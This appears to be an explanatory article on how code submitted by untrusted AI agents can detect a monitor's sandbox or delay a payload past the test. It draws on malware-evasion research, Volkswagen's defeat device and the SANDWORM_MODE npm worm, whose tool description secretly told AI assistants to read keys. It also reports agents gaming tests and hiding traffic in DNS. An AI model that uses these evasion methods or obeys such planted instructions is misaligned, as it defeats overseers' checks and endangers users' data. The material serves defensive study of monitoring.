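# Code that behaves differently in a monitor's sandbox than in production

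## What a sandboxed check is and how code can change its result

A sandboxed check is a trial run of a program in a place where it can do no damage. Security engineers have long tested suspicious software this way. The practice matters more now that AI agents, which carry out tasks by writing and running software, produce code faster than people can read it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists what these agents run without human review: shell commands that a model proposed, scripts from public package registries, build steps, and third-party plugins. Much of this code runs on a developer's machine, which also stores access keys for other machines.

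An untrusted agent is an AI system whose output may be harmful, whether through intent, through training or because an outsider manipulated it. The code it submits may be a program, a patch or a script. A monitor is an AI model or automated system that checks the agent's output. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the code can run without reaching real systems or data. Production is where the code will finally run, with real systems, data and users. The monitor often decides whether code may run in production by checking it in the sandbox.

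*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this sort at OpenAI, an AI reviewer that examines every code change proposed inside the company. By October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. The reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. With both abilities, a GPT-5 model caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

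### One check from start to finish

Suppose a company asks an agent for a script that backs up its customer database every night. The agent writes a script that reads the database, packs the contents into an archive, uploads the archive to a storage account and deletes any archive more than thirty days old.

The monitor prepares a sandbox with a small made-up database and a storage password that gives access to nothing of value. Software called a test harness then starts the submitted script, feeds it inputs and judges the outcome. The harness usually runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this setup for the institute's tests of AI agents, with the testing software sending commands into the sandbox. The institute considers three kinds of isolation separately: which tools the agent may use, how well the sandbox protects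 the host machine, and what the agent can reach over the network.

While the script runs, monitoring tools record the files it opens, the processes it starts and the network addresses it contacts. *Package Analysis*, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), records nearly the same information about software that strangers upload to public repositories. According to Google (2022), a member of the foundation, the project runs every package uploaded to the popular repositories. When Brown and Wheeler announced the first prototype, they reported that the project had found more than 200 malicious packages in one month on PyPI and npm, the main repositories for Python and JavaScript.

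The record can still have gaps, because an instrument logs only what passes through it. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot. The agent hid its traffic in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, which the network filter did not cover.

Five minutes later the backup script has finished. It read the fake database, wrote one archive and contacted only the storage account. The monitor saw nothing harmful, which makes this a clean result, and it approves the script. That night the script runs in production with the password to the real account, and it keeps running every night for months. Probably nobody looks at it again unless it breaks.

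The monitor watched only five minutes of a program that will run for months, and the program had only a few invented customers and a worthless password to work with. The password may matter most. *Tracekit Box* points out that an agent can send any credential it can read to anywhere, and so can a script, but the sandbox held nothing worth sending. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety when it is one of several layers of defence.

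### Reading code and running it

The monitor could also have examined the script without running it, which is called static analysis. A sandboxed check is dynamic analysis, because it runs the code and records what it does. A monitor can use both.

Executing, compiling and linting a program catch different problems. *MuninAI* (2026), a system that writes analysis code for research groups, labels every program it returns with one of these three checks (a linter scans source code for suspicious patterns). Compiling a C++ program verifies that its data types fit together, which linting an R program does not. Running a Python program exposes errors that appear only at run time, but a program that runs without errors may still produce a wrong result. *MuninAI* keeps the sandbox active from the moment a program loads its first module, because loading a Python module already executes some of its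 code.

AI agents are good at producing code that looks right, which is a strong reason to run it. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A patch was supposed to make certain database queries reject any value other than true or false. The agent put a guard in the correct place and added a test, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so 1 still got through. In one batch, a small AI reviewer that saw only the patches accepted all nine that left out required behaviour. The researchers then gave six reviewers the results of each project's official tests. On 122 new cases, five of the six caught more defects while rejecting fewer good patches, and two made no mistakes.

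A monitor checking new code, however, rarely has those official tests. When Guo and colleagues replaced them with automatically generated tests and static checks, the pipeline caught 76% of the defects in one held-out set and wrongly rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. The defects were accidental, and the code was not written to behave differently under test.

Static analysis has an advantage in that harder case because it can examine every branch of a program, whereas a dynamic check covers only the path taken in a given run. Its drawback is that a branch may depend on data or further code that arrives only in production.

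### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

To open a file or contact another machine, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mostly in which kernel handles these calls. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running AI-written code and sorts them into three classes on this basis.

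In a container, the host machine's kernel handles the program's system calls, and restrictions inside that kernel limit which calls the program may make. According to the security introduction from gVisor, an open-source sandbox project, the program still uses the kernel that the whole host depends on, so an attack that stays within the permitted calls can take over the host.

gVisor belongs to the second class, the user-space kernel. This is an ordinary program that plays the kernel's part. If the sandboxed code asks for its process number, gVisor looks the number up in a table of its own and passes no request to the host. A Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt is simply missing for the code inside. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a tool for running agents on clusters of machines, supports gVisor through a configuration setting.

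The third class is the microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel and a hardware-enforced boundary. The gVisor introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but criticizes their overhead, since each must reserve memory and boot a full kernel. MicroVMs have much less of this overhead. Wang and Zheng put start-up at about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a widely used microVM, compared with 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker containers run without administrator rights. An agent may launch dozens of commands a minute, so these delays add up, and people are tempted to choose whatever starts fastest.

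Engineers built containers, gVisor and microVMs to confine code, but stronger confinement does not necessarily stop code from detecting the sandbox. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison, code could read the identity of the host's kernel in the container, a synthetic kernel in gVisor, and a separate guest kernel in the microVM. If production uses a different class of sandbox from the test, or none, a program can detect that difference.

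### Cue, trigger and two behaviours

Environment-aware code behaves differently depending on where or when it runs. It needs a cue, which is anything the code can observe that is more common in a test than in production, or the reverse. It also needs a trigger, the condition under which the held-back behaviour, called the payload, starts.

The backup script already has a cue, a trigger and a payload, and the company asked for them. The cue is the age of the stored archives, the trigger fires when one is more than thirty days old, and the payload deletes company data. The storage account in the sandbox was empty, so the deletion branch never ran, and the monitor approved the script without seeing it delete anything.

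The branch may work as intended, it may contain a mistake that deletes every archive on the thirty-first night, or the agent may have put something else there, such as an extra upload of the customer database to an address of its choosing. The five-minute record is the same in all three cases. None of these versions has to detect a sandbox, because the date determines whether the branch runs.

A concealed trigger can also be crude. Failing to fire on many production nights only delays the payload, while firing once during the test exposes it, so a designer can set the trigger to stay inactive whenever it is unclear whether the code is running in the sandbox.

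### The Volkswagen emissions software

The best-documented example of a product that detected its own test is a car. Before a car goes on sale, regulators in the United States and Europe measure its exhaust on a dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car still while its wheels turn. The car follows a fixed speed profile, which is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American emission limits. When those responsible realised that they could not meet the limits and also attract enough buyers, they used software that recognised the published test profiles. The software ran the car in a mode that met the standard during tests but cut back the emission controls on the road, where nitrogen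 oxides rose to as much as 40 times the permitted level. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, analyses the engine software. It divides a defeat device, the legal term for such a mechanism, into a part that determines whether conditions rule out a test and a part that modifies the car's behaviour. When the engine started, Volkswagen's software checked that temperatures and air pressure lay within set ranges. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed, using up to seven pairs of curves, each pair an upper and a lower bound. Several pairs closely matched a known emissions test. Once the car had gone outside the bounds of every pair, the software switched to road behaviour. Until then it stayed in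 test behaviour, so nearly all its errors were to treat road driving as a test, which was the safer error for the manufacturer.

According to the same analysis, the Fiat 500X used a timer. After the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of a standard emissions test, its software reduced how often it cleaned out the catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and in a narrow sense a timer does not detect one.

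Repeating the official test would have kept producing clean results. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of cars on the road that did not match the laboratory figures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen employees then offered regulators innocent mechanical explanations for more than 18 months. Contag and colleagues later used static analysis to find potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 software images. They analyzed the code without running it because the engine software was hard to run in an emulator and because reading it let them cover every function.

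### Three origins of the same pattern

Most code that checks its environment is harmless. Programs check the date, operating system or available memory so that they can work on different machines, and Spectra Assure, a commercial scanner, lists clock and environment-variable queries among a package's routine behaviours. Developers also use feature flags, which turn a function on for only some users or machines. If a flag is off in the test and on in production, the code behaves differently even though nobody intended to deceive the monitor.

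The second origin is deliberate concealment, where a person or an AI agent adds the trigger to get the code past the check. Volkswagen did this, and so does anyone who writes a logic bomb, the old name for malicious code that stays dormant until some condition holds.

The third origin is optimisation against a test, which can happen without any plan to deceive. If training or repeated revision rewards an agent for passing a fixed test, it can favour code that passes under the test's particular conditions but does something else elsewhere. In documented cases, this has produced AI-written programs that recognise their benchmarks. One precaution is a held-out configuration, a test setting that the code's author never saw or received feedback on. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that OpenAI's coding model is learning to game its reviewer, but acknowledge that no clean direct measurement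 exists. As a proxy, they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to a correction, which is 46% of the time for the model's own changes and 53% for human ones. They interpret this as the reviewer being similarly effective on both so far, though the proxy could easily miss a subtle trick.

Any of these three can produce the same few lines of code, so a monitor that finds a conditional branch in submitted code cannot tell from the branch alone which one produced it. Names and comments are little help, since Volkswagen's test detector was labeled "acoustic condition". The code's author may also be hard to identify. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, the supplier, created the Volkswagen and Fiat mechanisms and that the carmakers then enabled them.

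Intent is even harder to judge in an older case. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The change addressed a stalling problem, and an engineer could have written the rule with only that in mind. But it also pushed carbon monoxide above the legal limit, and regulators at the time tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

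American law avoids this difficulty by leaving intent out of the definition. A defeat device is one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. Exceptions include starting the engine, protecting the vehicle from damage or accident, and conditions that the official test already substantially includes. A monitor can treat the backup script the same way. It can check, without knowing the agent's reasons, what the deletion branch does once there are old archives to delete and whether the company asked for that.

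## How code can tell a sandbox from a production machine

A sandbox has to contain a program, record what it does and be ready for the next one within minutes, using few enough resources to allow thousands of runs. A production machine has other work to do, and most of the cues that code can use to tell the two apart come from that difference in purpose. Much of what researchers know about these cues comes from malware analysis, where sandboxes usually imitate a Windows desktop and malware authors have spent more than a decade learning to recognise them. Bulazel and Yener's *A Survey On Automated Dynamic Malware Analysis Evasion and Counter-Evasion* covers about 200 works. Its rule of thumb is that the harder a cue is for malware to use, the harder it is for defenders to remove. The rule fits the oldest cues better than the newer ones.

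### Virtual hardware

Most malware sandboxes are virtual machines, in which a program called a hypervisor imitates the processor, disk and network card of a physical computer. The imitation has to be good enough to run ordinary software, which rarely checks the hardware in detail. *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of VMware, whose virtual machines always presented the same Intel motherboard from the 1990s. On a powerful host, a virtual machine could appear to have two AMD processors and eight gigabytes of memory on a board that predated both. Operating systems still ran because they didn't need to examine the board. VMware's virtual network and graphics cards also had identification numbers that no physical card has.

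Defenders began by renaming or deleting these giveaways. Processor makers then built support for virtualization into their chips, which removed many of the oddities in how virtual processors behaved. The most thorough remedy is to run each sample on a physical computer, known as a bare-metal sandbox. Bulazel and Yener call this promising but say that it helps only against cues in the processor, since a physical machine can look just as unused and isolated as a virtual one. They also doubt that it scales to industrial use. In *SoK*, a review of 84 papers that used malware sandboxes, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues found that none of the studies of known malware relied on bare metal.

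Real computers have come to look more like virtual machines. In *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) ran 269 checks for signs of a sandbox, taken from six public collections of evasion tricks, on seven sandbox platforms and three real Windows 11 computers. Between 1.9% and 7.6% of the checks fired in the sandboxes. An average of 9.1% fired on the real computers, more than in any of the sandboxes, largely because Windows 11 turns on parts of Microsoft's virtualization software by default.

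### The time cost of monitoring

Some instructions in a virtual machine pass control to the hypervisor and back, which takes time, and logging each action takes a little more. Code can measure the delay. Faster hardware does not hide the sandbox, because a virtual machine is sometimes faster than a physical one. As Garfinkel and colleagues point out, reading a value from a physical device may take a hundred processor cycles, while a virtual device may return it in one if the value is in the processor's cache. Virtualization therefore changes the relative speeds of different operations and how much those speeds vary from one run to the next. Code can detect these changes without a clock by running two operations side by side and counting how many of each finish.

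Defenders can slow the sandbox's clock to hide the overhead, or move the monitoring tools out of the virtual machine and observe it from the hypervisor. Moving the tools out also avoids the traces they leave inside the machine, such as extra processes and altered system functions. Alrawi and colleagues recommend keeping few tools inside and capturing network traffic from outside.

Neither measure affects clocks on other computers, so code can check the slowed clock against the timing of messages from outside. In *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques*, Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues (2018) describe malware that uses an outside clock to detect debuggers, and they call countering it an open problem. The same reasoning applies to sandboxes. Keeping the sandbox offline prevents the comparison, but the missing connection can then reveal the sandbox.

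### Scarce resources

The security company McAfee reported more than 600,000 new samples a day in 2018, according to Afianian and colleagues. To analyze that many samples, sandbox operators run many virtual machines on each server, so each machine gets little memory, few processors and a small disk. They also limit how long each sample runs, which lets some malware pass the test by waiting until it ends.

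*SandPrint*, a 2016 study by Yokoyama and colleagues, measured how recognisable sandboxes are. The researchers submitted a measuring program to 20 malware analysis services and received reports from 76 distinct sandboxes. Many of these had presumably obtained the program through automatic exchanges between services. The researchers then trained a classifier on 25 characteristics, including hardware settings, and it reliably distinguished the sandboxes from normal systems.

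This class is the simplest to fix. *SandPrint* notes that an operator can assign more memory or vary the settings from one sandbox to the next. These changes reduce the number of sandboxes each server can run, and they don't give a sandbox the history of use that a production machine has.

### No signs of past use

After each test, the operator restores the sandbox to a saved starting state so that leftovers from one sample cannot affect the next. The reset also erases any history the machine has gathered. People's own computers accumulate browsing records, error logs, temporary files and remnants of uninstalled programs. In *Spotless Sandboxes*, Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017) called these traces "wear and tear" and tested whether malware could use them to detect a sandbox.

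The researchers wrote a program that recorded only counts, sizes and dates, to protect people's privacy, and collected results from 270 real computers in 35 countries. Most of the owners were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers also collected results from 98 sandbox instances belonging to 16 operators and from 22 fresh installations of Windows. The differences were often very large. The average real computer had a record of about 28,000 different web addresses, compared with 14 for the average sandbox.

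The researchers then trained decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, on 71 real computers and 71 artificial ones. They counted mistaking a sandbox for a real computer as ten times as bad as the opposite error, which biased the trees towards staying hidden, as Volkswagen's software was. On 98 other machines, half of them real, the trees were right 92.86% of the time, mistaking two sandboxes for real computers and five real computers for sandboxes.

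Miramirkhani and colleagues simulated a defender fixing the most revealing numbers by repeatedly removing the most useful measurement and training again. Accuracy was still above 90% after they had removed 20. Any single category of measurement, such as disk or network traces, was also enough for about 93% accuracy or better. Bulazel and Yener's rule does not hold here, because code can read a count with one ordinary request, while the defender has to make dozens of counts plausible together.

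The 92.86% probably overstates how well the trees would do against an unfamiliar sandbox. Fifty of the 98 sandbox instances belonged to one search engine, and the researchers split the instances at random, so that operator's machines almost certainly ended up in both training and testing. But malware might do better than the trees, because it could also examine the contents of files and messages, which the researchers left alone for privacy reasons.

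Raising the counts is also not enough, because they have to suit the machine's age. Operators set up a sandbox once and reuse it, so the sandboxes were typically older than the real computers, with a median age of about two years compared with one, judging by installation dates. Yet they showed few signs of use. A statistical model that estimated age from wear and tear made much larger errors on sandboxes, with a mean squared error of 4.45 compared with 0.75 on real computers.

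Miramirkhani and colleagues proposed two defences but built neither. An operator could copy a computer that somebody has used, but would have to find and remove all the private information without removing the signs of use, and the copy would slowly go out of date. Or the operator could artificially age a fresh machine by installing and deleting programs and browsing the web with the clock set back, though the researchers were unsure how convincing the result would be. According to Sui and colleagues, defenders have since adopted artificial ageing, which they have to repeat periodically.

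### No network and no users

Malware in a sandbox with open internet access could send spam or attack other computers, so operators block most connections or redirect them to imitation services. The imitations tend to accept requests that real services would reject. Some sandboxes returned an address for every internet name that code looked up, including names that did not exist. Code could recognize others by a fixed address or an unusually fast connection.

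A sandbox also usually has no person using it, so malware can check whether the mouse ever moves, or wait for someone to click on something. Sandbox operators responded with scripts that move the mouse, press keys and open programs. Alrawi and colleagues describe a research team that went further and invented owners for eight machines, including a doctor, a gamer and a bank teller, to tempt the people operating the malware into exploring the machines.

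Bulazel and Yener considered checks for human presence extremely difficult to defeat and expected them to matter more as other cues disappeared. A script can easily produce mouse movements, but to defeat these checks it must also produce a believable pattern of work.

### Missing installed software

Sandbox images contain little beyond the operating system and some common programs, since each addition takes up space and needs updating. Sui and colleagues studied the absence of AI software from these images. This software has spread quickly among developers and leaves many traces, including settings folders, stored models, access keys, background services and supporting packages.

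The researchers gathered 284 open-source AI projects from GitHub and searched their documentation and configuration files for traces that the software would leave on a Windows machine. Their main list has 450 traces. The paper credits these to all 284 projects, but according to its tables, they came from 41 projects, and a longer list of 4,150 came from 253, with some projects contributing to both. In February 2026 the researchers checked the seven sandbox platforms and the three real computers for the traces on both lists.

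Twelve traces appeared only on the real computers, including the settings folders of AI coding assistants, a store of downloaded models and an access key for OpenAI's services. But the comparison was small. All three computers had the same hardware and had AI tools installed, and the researchers ran each probe once. They chose the twelve traces after seeing the results and did not test them on a new group of people's computers, so they have no accuracy figure to compare with the 92.86%. Judged by these traces alone, an office computer without AI tools would look like a sandbox. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that any malware yet uses the twelve traces.

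To test whether installing AI software caused the difference, the researchers added software to a clean Windows 11 machine in 214 steps, measuring as they went. The share of traces from the longer list found on the machine rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the share for conventional virtual machine checks, used as a control, stayed between 5.1% and 5.5%. This shows that installing AI software caused the difference, but most of the rise came from traces of limited use for spotting a sandbox. Of the 735 traces present at the end, 719 were Python packages, the category that separated real computers from sandboxes least well.

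The researchers also faked the traces with empty folders, invented settings and open network ports. This raised the share to 39.6%, and adding packages and filler data had no further effect. Since 214 steps of real installation had produced less than half that share, a machine with every fake in place would be unusual for having too many traces. Simple checks, such as whether a folder was empty, also identified four of five tested items as fake or incomplete. The fifth was left over from a genuine installation.

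Sui and colleagues conclude that imitating AI software convincingly takes far more effort than detecting a poor imitation. An operator can instead install the real tools, as the researchers did, but then has to keep updating them.

### Sandboxes for AI-written code

Sandboxes for AI-written code face much the same cost constraints as malware sandboxes. The operator typically starts one from a standard image, runs a script and discards the sandbox minutes later. The sandbox often has no internet access and holds only made-up data and passwords. How well these features distinguish it from production depends on where the code will run afterwards.

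If production is a developer's laptop, nearly every class of cue applies. The laptop has a history of use and a person at the keyboard. It probably also has some of the AI tools that Sui and colleagues looked for, since a developer who uses a coding agent has usually installed at least that agent.

A server differs much less from a sandbox than an end user's computer does. It is often a virtual machine or container, nobody moves a mouse on it, and its operators may regularly replace it with a fresh copy. Miramirkhani and colleagues studied only end users' computers, so their accuracy figure does not apply to servers.

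When Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products, they also tested what code inside each one could learn about the host machine. Their 28 probes revealed nothing about the host in two of the three microVMs, one detail in the third, two in gVisor and ten in the container.

These counts would be misleading as a ranking of how detectable the products are. The container revealed the most because it showed the host's actual processor, memory and disks, but those details make it look like an ordinary computer. gVisor gave the processor model as "unknown", which is conspicuous. Two of the microVMs had about half a gigabyte of memory by default, on a host with 64 gigabytes. All five products used universal time, which is common on servers but unusual on laptops. None of these details helps code tell the sandbox from production if production runs the same product with the same settings.

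Passwords, data and network access are harder to make identical in the sandbox and in production. Code can discover that a password is fake by trying it, because the real service will refuse it. An imitation service could accept the password but may differ from the real one in other ways. The monitor can make a fake database larger and more plausible, but it cannot supply the real password without giving up the protection that the sandbox provides.

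A monitor can leave the cues in place and watch for code that reads them. Miramirkhani and colleagues suggest this as a short-term defence and warn that malware can switch to cues that nobody is watching. Sui and colleagues expect false alarms from ordinary programs but did not measure how many. A monitor of AI-written code is better placed than a malware analyst to tell which reads are suspicious, because it usually has the source code and a description of the task. For example, it can flag a backup script that counts browser cookies, since backing up files doesn't require that.

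### Why a compatible machine is still detectable

Garfinkel and colleagues, some of whom worked for the virtualization companies VMware and XenSource, argued that better engineering would never make virtual machines completely indistinguishable from physical ones. They were responding to the common intuition that this should take only a little more work, since virtual machines already run the same software at nearly the same speed.

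They reply that compatibility and transparency, their word for being indistinguishable, are separate goals. A compatible virtual machine has to behave correctly only where ordinary software depends on it, while a transparent one has to match a physical machine in everything a hostile program might measure, which its designers cannot know in advance. The makers of virtual machines also compete on speed, so they optimise common operations. A program that deliberately performs uncommon ones can cause a slowdown that reveals the virtual machine.

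The differences between a sandbox and a production machine can't be removed one by one, because hiding one tends to enlarge another. A hypervisor takes up some of the processor's cache, its small store of fast memory, leaving less for the code inside than there should be. The hypervisor could hide the shortfall by simulating the cache in software, but that would slow down every use of memory. It could then slow the machine's clock to hide the delay, but the clock would fall further behind others on the network.

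This approach ultimately means simulating the entire computer cycle by cycle, which Garfinkel and colleagues say would make it run about 25,000 times slower. Malware could then avoid any machine as slow as a desktop from ten or twenty years earlier and lose almost no valuable targets.

The argument assumes a determined adversary, and it is convincing in that case. The paper nevertheless presents this as little cause for concern, because it predicts that companies will move more of their production systems onto virtual machines, so malware that avoids virtual machines will miss more and more victims. The results from Windows 11 computers fit that prediction. But the prediction covers only virtualization. A sandbox can run on the same hypervisor as production and still lack its history, traffic and working passwords.

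### What a more realistic sandbox reveals

A detectable sandbox can still be useful, because a program can react only to the cues it checks, and no program checks them all. *Reducing Malware Analysis Overhead with Coverings* (2021) uses this fact to reduce the heavy overhead of hiding cues. It proposes a system that selects a small set of sandbox configurations aimed at the cues a sample is most likely to check. This should work well against malware that reuses known tricks, but it offers less protection against an agent that invents a new check.

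Alongside their review, Alrawi and colleagues tested how much careful configuration helps. They ran 1,471 recent malware samples from eight families in two sandboxes, for up to two minutes in each. They left one sandbox close to its default settings. In the other they installed 18 programs, including mail and messaging software, and added 280 fake documents, saved passwords and browser cookies. A script simulated mouse and keyboard activity, and the monitoring ran outside the virtual machine.

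On average, the expected file activity appeared in 1.6 times as many samples in the prepared sandbox as in the other. The ratio was 4.5 for network activity and 4.6 for changes to the Windows registry, where the system keeps its settings. It was 11.3 for mutexes, the locks that malware uses to stop a second copy of itself from running. In the Agent Tesla family, 47.5% of samples produced malicious network activity in the prepared sandbox, and none did in the other.

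These differences cannot all be attributed to realism. The prepared sandbox was VMRay, a commercial product, and the plain one was Cuckoo, which is free, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of realism from the effects of the product and its monitoring method. Some of the ratios are also large because the plain sandbox recorded so little. For most families, it showed none of the expected registry activity.

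Even in the prepared sandbox, 70.5% of Formbook samples did not run properly because of their defences against analysis. Of those, 97% tried to detect monitoring tools, while about 17% detected the virtual machine. This suggests that hiding the tools would have mattered more than hiding the hypervisor.

In another family, BlackNET, 72% of samples crashed because the sandbox lacked components they needed or ran a version of Windows they were incompatible with. Those samples escaped analysis without having to recognise the sandbox. An agent's script can escape analysis in the same way if it stops at a missing library during the test and that library is installed in production.

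## How harmful behaviour is held back until the test is over

Malware authors can hide a payload without detecting the sandbox by making it depend on something that a short test does not include. Afianian and colleagues divide sandbox evasion methods into those that rely on detecting the sandbox and those that do not. They saw malware authors gradually moving to the second kind because sandbox makers had concentrated on hiding the cues that reveal a sandbox. Even a sandbox identical to production will miss such a payload if monitoring stops before the payload's condition is met, for example after five minutes.

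### Five triggers in a backup script

Suppose the payload in the nightly backup script is an extra upload of the customer database. The simplest trigger is a delay. The script checks its installation time and starts the extra uploads three days later, so it makes only a normal backup during the five-minute test. The condition compares two times, as the script already does to decide which archives are old.

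A fixed calendar date works in much the same way, except that every copy starts on the same day, whatever its install date. A test run after that date would expose the payload, so this trigger suits an author who knows roughly when the test will happen. An agent that submits code for immediate review knows the timing quite precisely.

The trigger can also be a rare input or a count. The upload might start after the hundredth backup, or when the database contains one particular customer number. If the monitor fills its test database with 50 customer numbers picked at random from ten million, the chosen number turns up in about one test in 200,000. An agent that has seen the real database can pick a number it knows is there. If the agent adds an independent condition that holds in one test in a thousand, the upload starts in only about one test in 200 million. In production, the code runs every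 night for months, and the two conditions need to coincide only once.

The payload can sit in a function that the test never calls. A backup script usually includes a function for restoring the data. But the company asked for backups, so the monitor tests only those, and nobody calls the restore function until a disk fails.

The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that imitated a legitimate tool for keeping data in order. It first appeared on npm in June 2026 and recorded millions of downloads. Malicious npm packages often run their code during installation, but this one started its malware from the function that stores an item. A check that only installed the package would not have triggered the malware, but almost any program that used the package would call that function.

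Finally, the script can fetch its instructions from outside. Each night it might download a small settings file, as much legitimate software does. During the test the file contains nothing unusual. After approval, whoever controls the address changes the file, and the script carries out the new instructions. The harmful instructions therefore need not exist until the test is over, whereas with the other triggers they are somewhere in the submitted code, where a reader might find them. The indexed-btree package also used this method. It downloaded its later stages in encrypted pieces from a program stored on a blockchain, then deleted its files and removed the trigger from the installed package.

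### How much a longer test reveals

Test lengths have mostly been a matter of habit. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 papers that ran malware in sandboxes. Run times ranged from 30 seconds to an hour, with two and five minutes the most common, and none of the papers supported its choice with an experiment.

To measure what companies do in practice, the researchers also submitted a harmless program that contacted their own server every ten seconds. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it. Twenty-three ran it once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes. Five ran it repeatedly, for two or three minutes each time. The other four shortened the program's pauses, so its messages arrived in a burst.

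For the main experiment, Küchler and colleagues recorded 100,000 malware samples in an emulator, which imitates a whole computer in software and can log every instruction. They divided each program into basic blocks, short stretches of code with no branch inside, and noted when each block ran. Most samples either finished within two minutes or were still running after ten. In both groups, nearly all the activity came from code that had started early. Of the blocks that ran at all, 98% did so in the first two minutes. The number of system calls kept rising steadily, but mostly because the same code was repeating, as when ransomware encrypts one file after another. A classifier trained to recognise malware was most accurate with data from the first two minutes.

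*The rhythm of execution* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model of how new information arrives during a run. It put the probability of learning something more at 0.092 after three minutes and 0.074 after five. Those odds may not justify a longer run for a company that sorts malware by the thousand, but a 7% chance of missing something is considerable when a monitor is deciding whether a program may handle real customer data.

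How much a short run reveals also depends on which behaviour is measured. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Rossow and others that ran samples for up to an hour. Five minutes revealed 95% of the network protocols the samples used but only 23.6% of the machines they contacted.

None of these figures covers code written to wait, because of how the researchers calculated them. Let *B*(*t*) be the number of different blocks that have run by time *t*, and let *T* be the end of the recording. The relative coverage at time *t* is then

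*R*(*t*) = *B*(*t*) / *B*(*T*).

A payload set to run on the third day adds nothing to *B*(*t*) or *B*(*T*). A program that spends its first ten minutes making a real backup can therefore reach 100% coverage within two minutes, whether or not it contains a payload. Wang and colleagues' model has the same limitation because it extrapolates from the recorded rate of new information, which a timed payload does not affect until it starts.

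In the same experiment, Küchler and colleagues also estimated how much of each sample's total code had run, generally between 10% and 40%. Much of the code that didn't run was probably harmless, such as error handling and library functions that the program never needed, but the recording contains no evidence of what that code would have done.

They also found that pauses, meaning requests to the operating system to sleep, made a marked difference in only about 3% of samples. That figure doesn't cover programs that exit and check the date the next time they start, which is roughly how both of the long delays described below worked.

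### The SANDWORM_MODE packages

In February 2026 the security company Socket reported 19 malicious npm packages from two accounts. Many had names that a developer could mistake for those of popular software, including the coding assistant Claude Code. According to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack*, they also performed the expected functions of the packages they imitated. The campaign is named SANDWORM_MODE after a setting in the code.

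On a developer's machine, the first stage began 5 to 30 seconds after a program loaded the package. It collected npm and GitHub access tokens, environment variables that looked like passwords, and cryptocurrency wallet keys. It sent any wallet keys to the attackers immediately. SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack*, an independent analysis, notes that the timer for this delay did not keep the host program running. A test that loaded the package and exited within five seconds would therefore have missed even the first stage.

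The second stage contained the worm. It used the stolen tokens to publish infected versions of the victim's packages and to insert a malicious package into the victim's projects, where it could reach other developers. It changed the settings of Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, so that new projects on the machine carried the infection. It also searched password managers and notes.

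Another part connected a rogue tool to the victim's AI coding assistants. The tool's description contained hidden instructions telling them to read the developer's keys without mentioning it. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, found that the tool saved the keys to disk, but found no code that sent the saved copies anywhere, so the tool may have been unfinished.

This second stage waited 48 hours, plus up to 48 more. The malware calculated the extra time from the names of the machine and its user, so the delay varied between machines. Each time it ran, it compared the current time with the date on the package's folder and stopped if too little time had passed, rather than sleeping through the wait. Restarting the computer did not change the delay. Raj puts a typical sandbox run at 30 to 120 seconds, which is long enough to record the first stage but far too short to reach the second.

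The worm skipped its two-day delay on automated build systems. Software companies use these systems to compile, test and publish code, often on a fresh machine that they delete when the job is done. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) says the worm did so because the delay would never end on a machine that exists for ten minutes. Build systems also tend to hold the tokens for publishing software, which the worm needed to spread.

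Code that evades testing usually withholds its harmful behaviour on machines that look like sandboxes. Build machines resemble sandboxes because they are new, have no human user and run code automatically, yet in this case they received the full payload at once. A tester whose sandbox looked like a build system could have seen the second stage within minutes.

The delay hid the worm but not the earlier token theft. A careful monitor should detect a text-colouring package reading publishing tokens, even in a sandbox where the tokens are fake. The scanner from Raj's company, Endor Labs, flagged the packages two to five minutes after publication, without needing to see either stage run. It flagged them because they contained a large obfuscated payload, decrypted and ran it automatically, and came from an author who had published several lookalikes in a short time.

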